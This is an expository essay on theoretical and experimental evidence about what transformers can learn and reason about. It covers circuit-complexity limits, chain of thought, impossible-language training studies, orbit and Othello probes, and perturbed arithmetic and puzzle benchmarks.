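William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They studied transformers whose internal numbers have a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a very simple kind of circuit can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. The circuit has a fixed depth, however long the input, and its gates can do little more than count how many of their inputs are on. The class of problems these circuits solve is called TC⁰, and it still includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers.

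A shell game gives an example of a problem that probably lies outside it. A ball is under one of five cups. Someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "exchange cups 2 and 5", and the question is where the ball ends up. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that this problem is as hard as any in a larger class called NC¹. Most experts believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve the five-cup game in one pass for lists of every length, however well anyone trains it. (With four cups the problem falls back inside TC⁰, for reasons to do with the algebra of rearrangements.)

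Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu (2024) have since proved a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption. Their problem is a chain of lookups, in which each answer gives the location of the next lookup. They showed that to solve a chain with as many steps as it has layers, a text-generating transformer must become much wider as the input grows.

These are impossibility results about a method, and a larger training set cannot overcome them. But they are a poor basis for contrasting machines with people, because a person given a list of a thousand swaps can't tell at a glance where the ball is either, and has to go through the list and keep track.

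### Writing the steps down

A transformer can also keep track of the ball if it writes down each position. Suppose the ball starts under cup 3, and the list says to swap cups 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, then 5 and 1. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in a single pass, while one that uses a chain of thought writes the ball's position after each swap, "5", then "5", then "1". Each of these passes is easy because it needs only the last position written and the next swap.

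In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup game and every other problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual meaning of "tractable". The proofs assume a slightly altered version of one standard network component. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year for transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision.

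This theorem complicates the use of complexity theory against language models. Van Rooij has defended a "tractable cognition thesis", which holds that human thinking uses only tractable computations. If she is right, some transformer with a chain of thought could represent those computations. The theorem does not show that training would produce this transformer, or that its chain of thought would be short enough to be practical.

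*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) considers adding layers instead of written steps. Merging neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements reduces a list of 1,024 to 512, then 256, and so on, until one remains after ten rounds. A list of about a million takes twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose depth grows at this slow rate can solve the cup game in one pass. They also trained transformers on problems of this type and found that the depth needed in practice closely matched the theory. So a large model with a fixed number of layers may handle quite long lists in one pass before the limit matters, and the limit is no reason to expect it to fail on short ones.

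### Claims that transformers are Turing-complete

Optimists sometimes say that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved a result of this kind in 2019 for a transformer that can generate any number of steps and whose internal numbers have unlimited precision. Real models store each number in a few bits, often 16 or fewer, and can attend to only a limited amount of text. *Reclaiming AI* cites this result along with others about networks it calls "highly idealised".

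Some idealisation is normal. A laptop isn't strictly Turing-complete either, because its memory is finite, but it still runs useful programs. Unlimited precision is a more serious departure from real machines, because a single number with endless digits could store an entire library. The later results on chain of thought don't assume it, so they are better evidence about real systems. But Turing-completeness is not strong evidence of reasoning. Very simple devices have it, and what they compute depends entirely on the program they are given. A language model has to get that program from training.

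The table below lists each result's assumptions and which of the five impossibility claims it would support if the argument built on it were sound.

| Result or argument | What it assumes | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel argument (Lucas, Penrose) | People can know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent | Logic or mathematics rules out every machine that works by computation |
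| Majumdar's limit on certification | General intelligence is a property of a program's behaviour, and the examiner follows a computable procedure | None: it limits testing, not building |
| Ingenia theorem | NP-hard problems have no fast solution, and human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest distribution that a fast program can sample from | Intractable, for any method that learns from samples of behaviour |
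| Universal approximation | The function is continuous, the inputs are bounded, and the network can be as large as necessary | None: it counts against the claim that networks cannot represent the function |
| Limit on one pass (Merrill and Sabharwal) | A fixed number of layers, limited precision, and NC¹ larger than TC⁰ | Impossible by this method, but only for transformers that answer without writing steps |
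| Chain-of-thought results | Enough written steps, and parameters that somebody has chosen perfectly | None: they remove the limit on one pass |
| Turing-completeness of transformers | Unlimited steps and, in the 2019 proof, unlimited precision | None: it concerns what a transformer could represent, not what it learns |

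## Experiments on small models trained to test the argument

A theorem about what a transformer could compute does not show what it will learn to compute. To find out, researchers often train small networks from scratch on data they have generated or altered. A commercial language model's training data may contain the answer to almost any question, and outsiders cannot check. With a small model, the experimenter knows all the training data and, if the data are artificial, the exact rule that produced them. The experimenter can also train two identical networks on data that differ in one respect, and attribute any consistent difference in the results to the difference in the data.

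The small models in these experiments differ substantially from the systems people argue about. The usual one is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In these experiments it learns only by predicting the next token, with no training by reward and no chain of thought. The results therefore bear on whether one method can produce reasoning, and mostly on the first stage of that method. A larger or differently designed network might succeed where a small one fails.

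### Impossible languages

In a 2023 essay, Chomsky and colleagues claimed that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The online text linked this claim to a 2020 study by Bowers and Mitchell, as the two point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). In that study, recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects even in partly reversed English. Nobody had yet run the comparison on a transformer trained from scratch.

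Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the argument in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained copies of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it that supposedly no child could learn. Later studies used similar alterations. The table shows some of these alterations applied to a sentence that Chomsky made famous in 1957 as an example of grammatical nonsense.

| Alteration | Result |
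|---|---|
| None | Colorless green ideas sleep furiously |
| Swap each pair of neighbours | Green colorless sleep ideas furiously |
| Swap the first and third words | Ideas green colorless sleep furiously |
| Apply a fixed scramble that depends on the sentence's length | Sleep ideas colorless furiously green |
| Reverse the sentence | Furiously sleep ideas green colorless |

These studies measure how well a model has learned a language by its *perplexity* on sentences it has not seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity stayed lower on English than on the altered versions throughout training. The gap was large for scrambled sentences and small for some other alterations, including reversal.

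A perfect predictor would show no gap for most of these languages, because when an alteration can be undone, the altered sentence has the same probability as the original and so the same total penalty. A gap between English and reversed English therefore reveals a bias in the learner. Kallini and colleagues also tried random shuffling, which can raise the penalty even for a perfect predictor. Five different words have 120 possible orders, and no learner can predict which one will come up. That can add ln 120, about 4.8, to the penalty for the sentence, which multiplies the perplexity per word by up to 2.6. GPT-2's trouble with randomly shuffled English is therefore not evidence of a bias toward human languages.

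### Twelve languages, then nine

English might be a special case, so Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 models on twelve languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in the English version, so that every model was trained on the same content. For eleven of the twelve, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its impossible variants at every point they checked. In Italian, swapping neighbours lowered perplexity very slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

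The separation between real and impossible languages failed in comparisons across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier given only the perplexities scored 0.75 at telling real languages from impossible ones, where 1 would be perfect.

Yang and colleagues also tested a milder alteration, reordering only the words within noun phrases to produce sentences such as "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". No known language uses that order. GPT-2 predicted the reordered languages slightly better than the real ones, as measured by perplexity, probably because real languages have exceptions to their usual word order. English usually puts numbers before adjectives but allows "a beautiful five days", whereas the alteration imposed a single order everywhere. Applying English's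 own usual order without exception also made it easier to predict. Perplexity therefore partly measures how regular a language is, as well as how well it suits the learner. A second test checked whether each model assigned higher probability to sentences in the order it had been trained on. Models trained on the two unattested orders did worse on this test than models trained on the real languages.

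In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, with 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each, and on six altered versions of each language, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would produce (*p* = 0.892). In many cases, the two learning curves almost coincided. Difficulty also varied much more between languages than between a language and its impossible variants. Russian, for example, was harder than every scrambled version of most other languages.

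The results behind the count of 28 differ by type of change. Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder in eight cases out of nine, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. The studies conflict mainly over reversing the sentence, which made the language harder in only two of the nine cases, whereas Yang and colleagues found reversed sentences harder in all twelve of their languages. Swapping the first and third words also made the language harder in only two cases, but one would expect little difference, because the rest of the sentence stays in place.

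Technical choices may explain the conflict. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens at the spaces, while Yang and colleagues used tokenisers that other developers had already fitted to each language, and the training schedules also differed. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a real preference should not be so fragile. That seems fair, and any preference GPT-2 has for forward over backward sentences is weak.

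Wang and Ma offer a hint about where such preferences come from. Their GPT-2 learned English better than reversed English, while a recurrent network learned both about equally well. The odd-or-even rule for placing "not" hindered GPT-2 on a small set of simple sentences, but hardly at all on a larger, more varied set. They trained each network only once per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

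### Disputes over the comparisons

The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 to one of the original comparisons, in which Kallini and colleagues had replaced the ending of English verbs with a separate marker. In the "possible" version, the marker directly follows the verb, as in "He clean s his very messy bookshelf". In the "impossible" version, it comes four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The second version requires counting, which human grammars supposedly never do. But it also separates the marker from its verb, which human grammars often do, so GPT-2 might have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting.

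A fairer comparison would test the counting rule against a rule about phrases, such as "put the marker after the object". Both rules put the marker in the same place in the bookshelf sentence, because its object is four words long. In "He clean his room every single day", the phrase rule puts the marker after "room" and the counting rule puts it after "single". Hunter himself recognised that his analysis does not settle whether models prefer the phrase rule, as Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*.

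Bowers and Mitchell think the studies support Chomsky. The languages that were hard for GPT-2 to learn were either random or, in the case of the fixed scrambles, a collection of unrelated languages, one for each sentence length, so any learner would struggle with them. Bowers and Mitchell give more weight to the impossible languages that GPT-2 learned easily, because a model that readily learns even a few of these is not a good model of a child. They add that failures alone prove nothing, since the No Free Lunch theorems guarantee that every learner does badly on something.

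This is a strong argument against treating language models as models of children. It does not justify the phrase "with equal facility", because swapping neighbours is neither random nor a combination of languages. Swapping also made most languages harder to learn in both multilingual studies. Every learner must do badly on something, but the particular things it does badly on are informative.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two linguists on the other side of this dispute, argued in a 2025 article that transformers have inductive biases that align with human language, such as a preference for keeping related words close together. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they argue that the success of language models counts against the view that the necessary biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases as such. They also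 cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. So even for people, "impossible" may not mean unlearnable. Chomsky's supporters cite the same experiment because different brain regions handled the two languages.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, prefer to use the models as research instruments. Researchers can train a network on an impossible language, which would be unethical to do with a child, then change the network's design and try again. Kallini and Potts suggest weakening the models' memory, which is effectively perfect over long stretches of text, to see whether this makes their preferences more like those of humans.

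### Larger models and the same languages

GPT-2 is small, and the pattern might change in larger models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on altered English. The table gives the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the words after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
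| Put every other word first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Fixed scramble for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random scramble | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages by relying on meaning more than on grammar, and that this brings the evidence closer to Chomsky's view. But the larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the scrambling worked, and a person who knows English can likewise learn to read it backwards. Size alone also mattered less than the table suggests. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed scramble was 21.8% at half a billion parameters and 22.5% at seven billion, and it fell only in the largest model. Much of the difference from GPT-2 therefore probably comes from earlier training.

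Leivada and colleagues question whether a model's probabilities measure its grasp of grammar. They gave eight existing models, with up to 32 billion parameters, sets of nearly identical sentences. If probability tracked grammar, the models should have given the lowest probability to "a glass of water cold". They consistently gave a lower one to "a glass of cold laptops", which is grammatical but absurd. So a model's probabilities mix grammar with everything else that makes a sentence unlikely, which is a problem for linguists who use them as a test of grammar. The result is also a problem for the essay's wider complaint that the programs cannot tell possible facts from impossible ones, since the models evidently treat a glass of water as more likely than a glass of laptops, whatever the reason.

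### What a missing language bias implies

If the critics are right that transformers lack the bias that makes children favour human languages, then transformers are a poor model of how children learn, and their success with English does not show that children could learn a language without that bias. Linguists care about this dispute mainly because of what it implies about how children learn.

It implies much less about reasoning. Ziv and colleagues define impossible languages as those that violate innate, specifically linguistic biases. A learner could lack all of these biases and still reason about cause and effect. Similarly, people would not usually think less of a mathematician's reasoning because she could also learn a notation no child would pick up.

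The amount of data that language models need is a better reason for concern. Bowers and Mitchell note that they need many orders of magnitude more text than infants do. If this is because the models' biases are weak in general, the models may also do badly on new problems that come with only a few examples, as many of the problems people reason about do. Planetary motion is a good subject for testing this, because physicists know the law and therefore the right bias.

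### A network that predicts orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and to planets nobody has seen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict the positions of planets would learn Newton's law.

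A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, with the positions written as sequences of tokens. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

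Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, on a new task: to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the *m*s are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should have needed few examples. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

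For a larger test they used about 10,000 simulated systems. An orbit does not reveal the mass of a small planet, since a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path, so they also supplied two true force values from each system in the test. They then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples. It returned five different formulas. One was

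$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which does not even contain the distance. Neither did two of the others. As a check, they applied the same search to a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

The strange formulas are easy to overinterpret. The search had to build a formula from sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and if the network's predictions follow no simple law, the search will return whatever fits best. A cosine in the result doesn't necessarily mean that the network contains a cosine law of gravity. It is safer to conclude that what the network had learned about orbits did not carry over to forces, although forces produced every orbit it had seen.

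Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the true force values for ten of them, then asked for the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet and a sun but not that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and a physicist who guessed what the numbers were could have filled in the missing values. Most of the models' answers were poor. All three had certainly read about Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. This was a small test with five solar systems, and it does not show how later models, or models with tools for fitting formulas, would perform.

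### Changing the design

In 2023 work cited by Vafa and colleagues, Pablo Lemos and others had already recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. This shows that the data were sufficient, but the designers had supplied much of the physics.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for weaker assumptions that would let an ordinary transformer learn the law of gravity. They first found a fault in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged in space. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that had not learned this arrangement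 well could hardly find the law. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

With those changes the network predicted orbits better, but it did so by working out the ellipse, as Kepler did, and not the force, as Newton did. To see what it had learned, the researchers used *linear probes*, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. When the network could see the last 100 positions, the probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force.

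Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions. The probes now accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force, and only about 90% for the ellipse. The reason lies in the mechanics. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term corrects for its acceleration **a**, the force divided by the mass. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve through them and extend it. Two positions give much less information about the curve, so the natural method is to compute the acceleration.

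This experiment is good evidence against the claim that a network trained to predict can only fit curves. The network was still trained to predict, and limiting its memory was enough to make it represent forces. The approach resembles Kallini and Potts's proposal to make language models more human by limiting their memory. But the researchers chose a memory of two steps because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two. They also gave every sun the same gravitational strength. In the original data the suns' masses varied, and a sun's mass cannot be inferred from two positions, so the method would need changes to work there. The network also did not produce an explicit law, and the researchers found the force with probes because they knew to look for it.

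The network with the longer memory made better predictions. Fitting ellipses didn't increase its error in training, because the simulated planets always moved in ellipses. A rocket firing its engine or a second star passing by would have exposed the difference between the two models, because Kepler's ellipses, unlike Newton's law, don't cover those cases. As with the sealed box with two lights, a learner that sees only undisturbed behaviour has little reason to prefer the explanation that would still hold under a disturbance.

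### How the inductive bias probe works

The force test depends on choosing one quantity to test. Vafa and colleagues also devised the *inductive bias probe*, a more general test of how a network generalises from small amounts of data. Unlike a linear probe, it does not involve examining the network's internals.

The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions, numbered 1 to 5. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. Networks first learn to predict the next step from long records of such walks. The underlying state is the walker's position, which the records never mention.

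The experimenter then gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, shows the trained network 100 labelled walks, and asks it to label new ones. This is repeated with fresh random labels. Consider three walks:

- A: right (ends at position 2)
- B: right, right, left (also ends at position 2)
- C: right, right (ends at position 3)

A learner that tracks position will always give A and B the same label, whatever the labels are in that round. It will give A and C different labels about half the time, because two random labels differ half the time. Compare it with a learner that notices only the last step. The labels here are invented:

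| Round | Tracks position: A, B, C | Notices only the last step: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The second learner separates A from B in half the rounds, although they end in the same place, and never separates A from C, although they do not. The two measures capture these two faults. If *m*(*x*) is the label that the network gives to walk *x*, then

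$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues use two scores, each rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether a network gives the same label to walks that end in the same state, and the second measures whether it distinguishes walks that end in different states. Both are necessary because a network that gave every walk the same label would score perfectly on the first while distinguishing nothing.

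On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer did worse than all the other designs tested, which process a sequence step by step and so may be better suited to keeping track of the current position. Every network's top prediction for the next step was legal 100% of the time, but that proves little, since staying put is always legal and a program that always predicted it would score the same.

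The orbit test used a version of the probe for continuous quantities, with 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and its predictions often differed even when two planets were in similar states.

### The Othello board

Othello is a harder test of the same kind. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers to change a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that even a linear probe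 works if it describes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Many people took this work as proof that predicting sequences can produce a world model.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on 20 million Othello games. In their detailed results, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, though their main text gives about 90% for all the networks. But the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing one board from another. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

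The researchers then looked at which boards the transformer treated as the same. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, so they split the second measure by whether the legal moves matched. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. The other designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had discs in the wrong colours but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the full state of the game.

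These findings do not contradict Li's, because the two methods measure different things. A linear probe is trained on many labelled boards to find any combination of the network's internal numbers that carries the board information, so it shows that the information is present. The inductive bias probe gives the network a few examples of a new task and shows which features it relies on by default. A network can therefore contain the board information without relying on it by default in a new task.

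The line with five positions suggests how this could happen. To predict the next step, a network needs to know only whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, since the three middle positions allow the same moves. To stay accurate for the rest of the walk, it must also keep track of the exact position. The network might then hold the exact position somewhere inside it, while the final layers, which produce the prediction, hold mostly the coarser fact. A little further training would tend to use whatever information is most readily available in those final layers. Nobody has shown that this happened in Othello, but it would explain both results.

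Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT's internal board is a single coherent model. A 2024 analysis that Vafa and colleagues cite describes it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that together usually give the right answer. A probe can succeed in this case too, because it detects the result and not how the network arrived at it.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformers on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves answered this correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the one that had not learned to predict them. So the earlier training did teach the network something about the board, even though the network did not organise its guesses around the board when it had only 100 examples.

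Othello-GPT and the orbit predictor each had one task, and a shortcut was good enough for it. A network that had to answer many kinds of question about the same board would gain more from representing the board, much as an agent with many goals needs a world model more than an agent with one goal does. Language models are closer to this case because their training text uses the same facts for many purposes. We might therefore expect them to generalise better than these small networks do, although the poor force predictions of the three large models in 2025 are some evidence against this.

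## Tests of large models on altered and unfamiliar problems

Outsiders can't check what a large commercial model was trained on, so they can't rule out that it memorised a correct answer. Researchers try to get round this by changing a problem's names, numbers or rules. A model that works out the answer should still solve the altered problem, while one that has only memorised the original problem and its answer should fail.

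The table shows a school problem and two altered versions. The kiwi example comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), and the plum example is invented.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problem | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. How many has he? | 190 |
| New name and numbers | Maya picks 31 plums on Friday, 47 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. How many has she? | 140 |
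| Irrelevant clause added | As in the first row, but five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. | 190 |

A model that solves the original problem but fails an altered version that is just as clear and easy has probably memorised something. A model that solves both did not recall the answer to the altered version, though it may have recalled the method, as people do in arithmetic. Failing both shows only that the problems are too hard for the model.

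None of these outcomes could show that human-level machine reasoning is impossible in principle. If a kind of model repeatedly fails on altered problems, that is evidence that it has not learned to reason, and weaker evidence that its training method will never produce reasoning. Success is evidence against both claims, and the evidence is stronger the less the problems resemble the training data.

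### School arithmetic with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems and tested 25 models on them. They also made longer versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. An even longer one also takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the call costs $18.

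The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The first two are small models from Microsoft and Google, and the others are from OpenAI. Only o1-preview is a reasoning model.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
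| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models cannot reason logically and instead try to copy steps from their training data. The results with new numbers weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the small models lost only a few points. The small models did much worse on the longer problems, but longer problems are harder for anyone.

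The researchers were also struck by how much scores varied from one set of 100 altered problems to another. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, which they thought one would not see in a pupil who understood the mathematics. But someone who slipped at random on 21 problems in every 100 would have scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4.1$$

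points, and Gemma2-9B's was 3.0. A pupil who made that many slips would vary just as much.

The average drop is open to doubt too. The original test of statistical significance treated the score on the 100 starting problems as exact, although 100 problems is a small sample. Critics proposed a different test, and a revised version of *GSM-Symbolic* concedes that the results are not significant on the critics' assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. (The other twelve may still have a small drop that 100 starting problems cannot reveal.)

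Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, stopped showing a drop when they asked it to write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, so it could apparently set up the problems but made mistakes in the calculations. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was that the model was repeating learned patterns. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so these results don't bear directly on the largest systems.

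Errors caused by an irrelevant clause are more serious, and the retest did not cover them. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, a shopper buys goods whose current prices add up to $291, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. The kiwi error is partly excusable, because sentences in school problems are usually there for a reason and readers look for a way to use them, but this hardly excuses the shopping error.

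Two years later, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reported nearly 4,500 tests of four models from 2024 and 2025, using the same 100 source problems altered in seven ways. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the unaltered problems and about 97% on those padded with irrelevant sentences, by a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not drop, while that of the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. The stronger models were mostly unaffected by the distractions, though these may have been easier to ignore than the detail about undersized kiwis.

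The models did much worse on problems with an impossible premise, where they should have pointed out the impossibility. (An invented example is a box of 12 eggs from which somebody removes 15.) The three larger models pointed it out only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. The smallest, Microsoft's phi4-mini, pointed it out 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which must have encouraged the models to calculate one, but with the same prompt they noticed missing information more than 90% of the time. Golsefid used GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, to mark these answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, a model that subtracts 15 eggs from 12 without comment isn't reasoning about the situation the problem describes.

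### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023; conference version 2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the method a problem requires, not just its numbers. They gave models eleven kinds of task, each in its usual form and under an unusual assumption. For example, they tested addition in base nine as well as base ten. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, "27" means 2 × 9 + 7, or 25, and "62" means 6 × 9 + 2, or 56. The sum is 81, which is written "100" in base nine.

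GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in other bases. Across the tasks, the models usually did better than guessing under the new rules but clearly worse than under the familiar ones. These results fall between what we would expect from pure memorisation, which would have failed completely under the new rules, and from a perfect grasp of place value, which would have shown no gap. They suggest that the models had learned a procedure, but mostly for the common case. The size of the gap is specific to the models of 2023, before developers began using rewards to train models to write long chains of thought.

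The sentence that Chomsky and colleagues proposed as a test needs altering for the same reason. Chomsky had already discussed "John is too stubborn to talk to" in a 1986 book, so ChatGPT may well have been trained on both the sentence and its explanation before Aaronson tried it in 2023. The essay has since made the sentence much more widely known, so a 2026 model shows very little by interpreting it correctly.

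A better test would keep the grammar and change the words. Someone else would do the arguing in "Priya is too cheerful to argue with", while Priya would do it in "Priya is too cheerful to argue". According to the essay, a program may work by analogy with "John ate" and so take Priya to be the one arguing in both sentences. That analogy would not easily explain a model that told the two apart across hundreds of such pairs with odd adjectives and verbs.

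### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple, four of whom had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published the best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It gave reasoning models puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

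The method for moving *n* disks is to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the *n* − 1 on top of it. This takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. The accuracy of all the reasoning models fell to almost nothing once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

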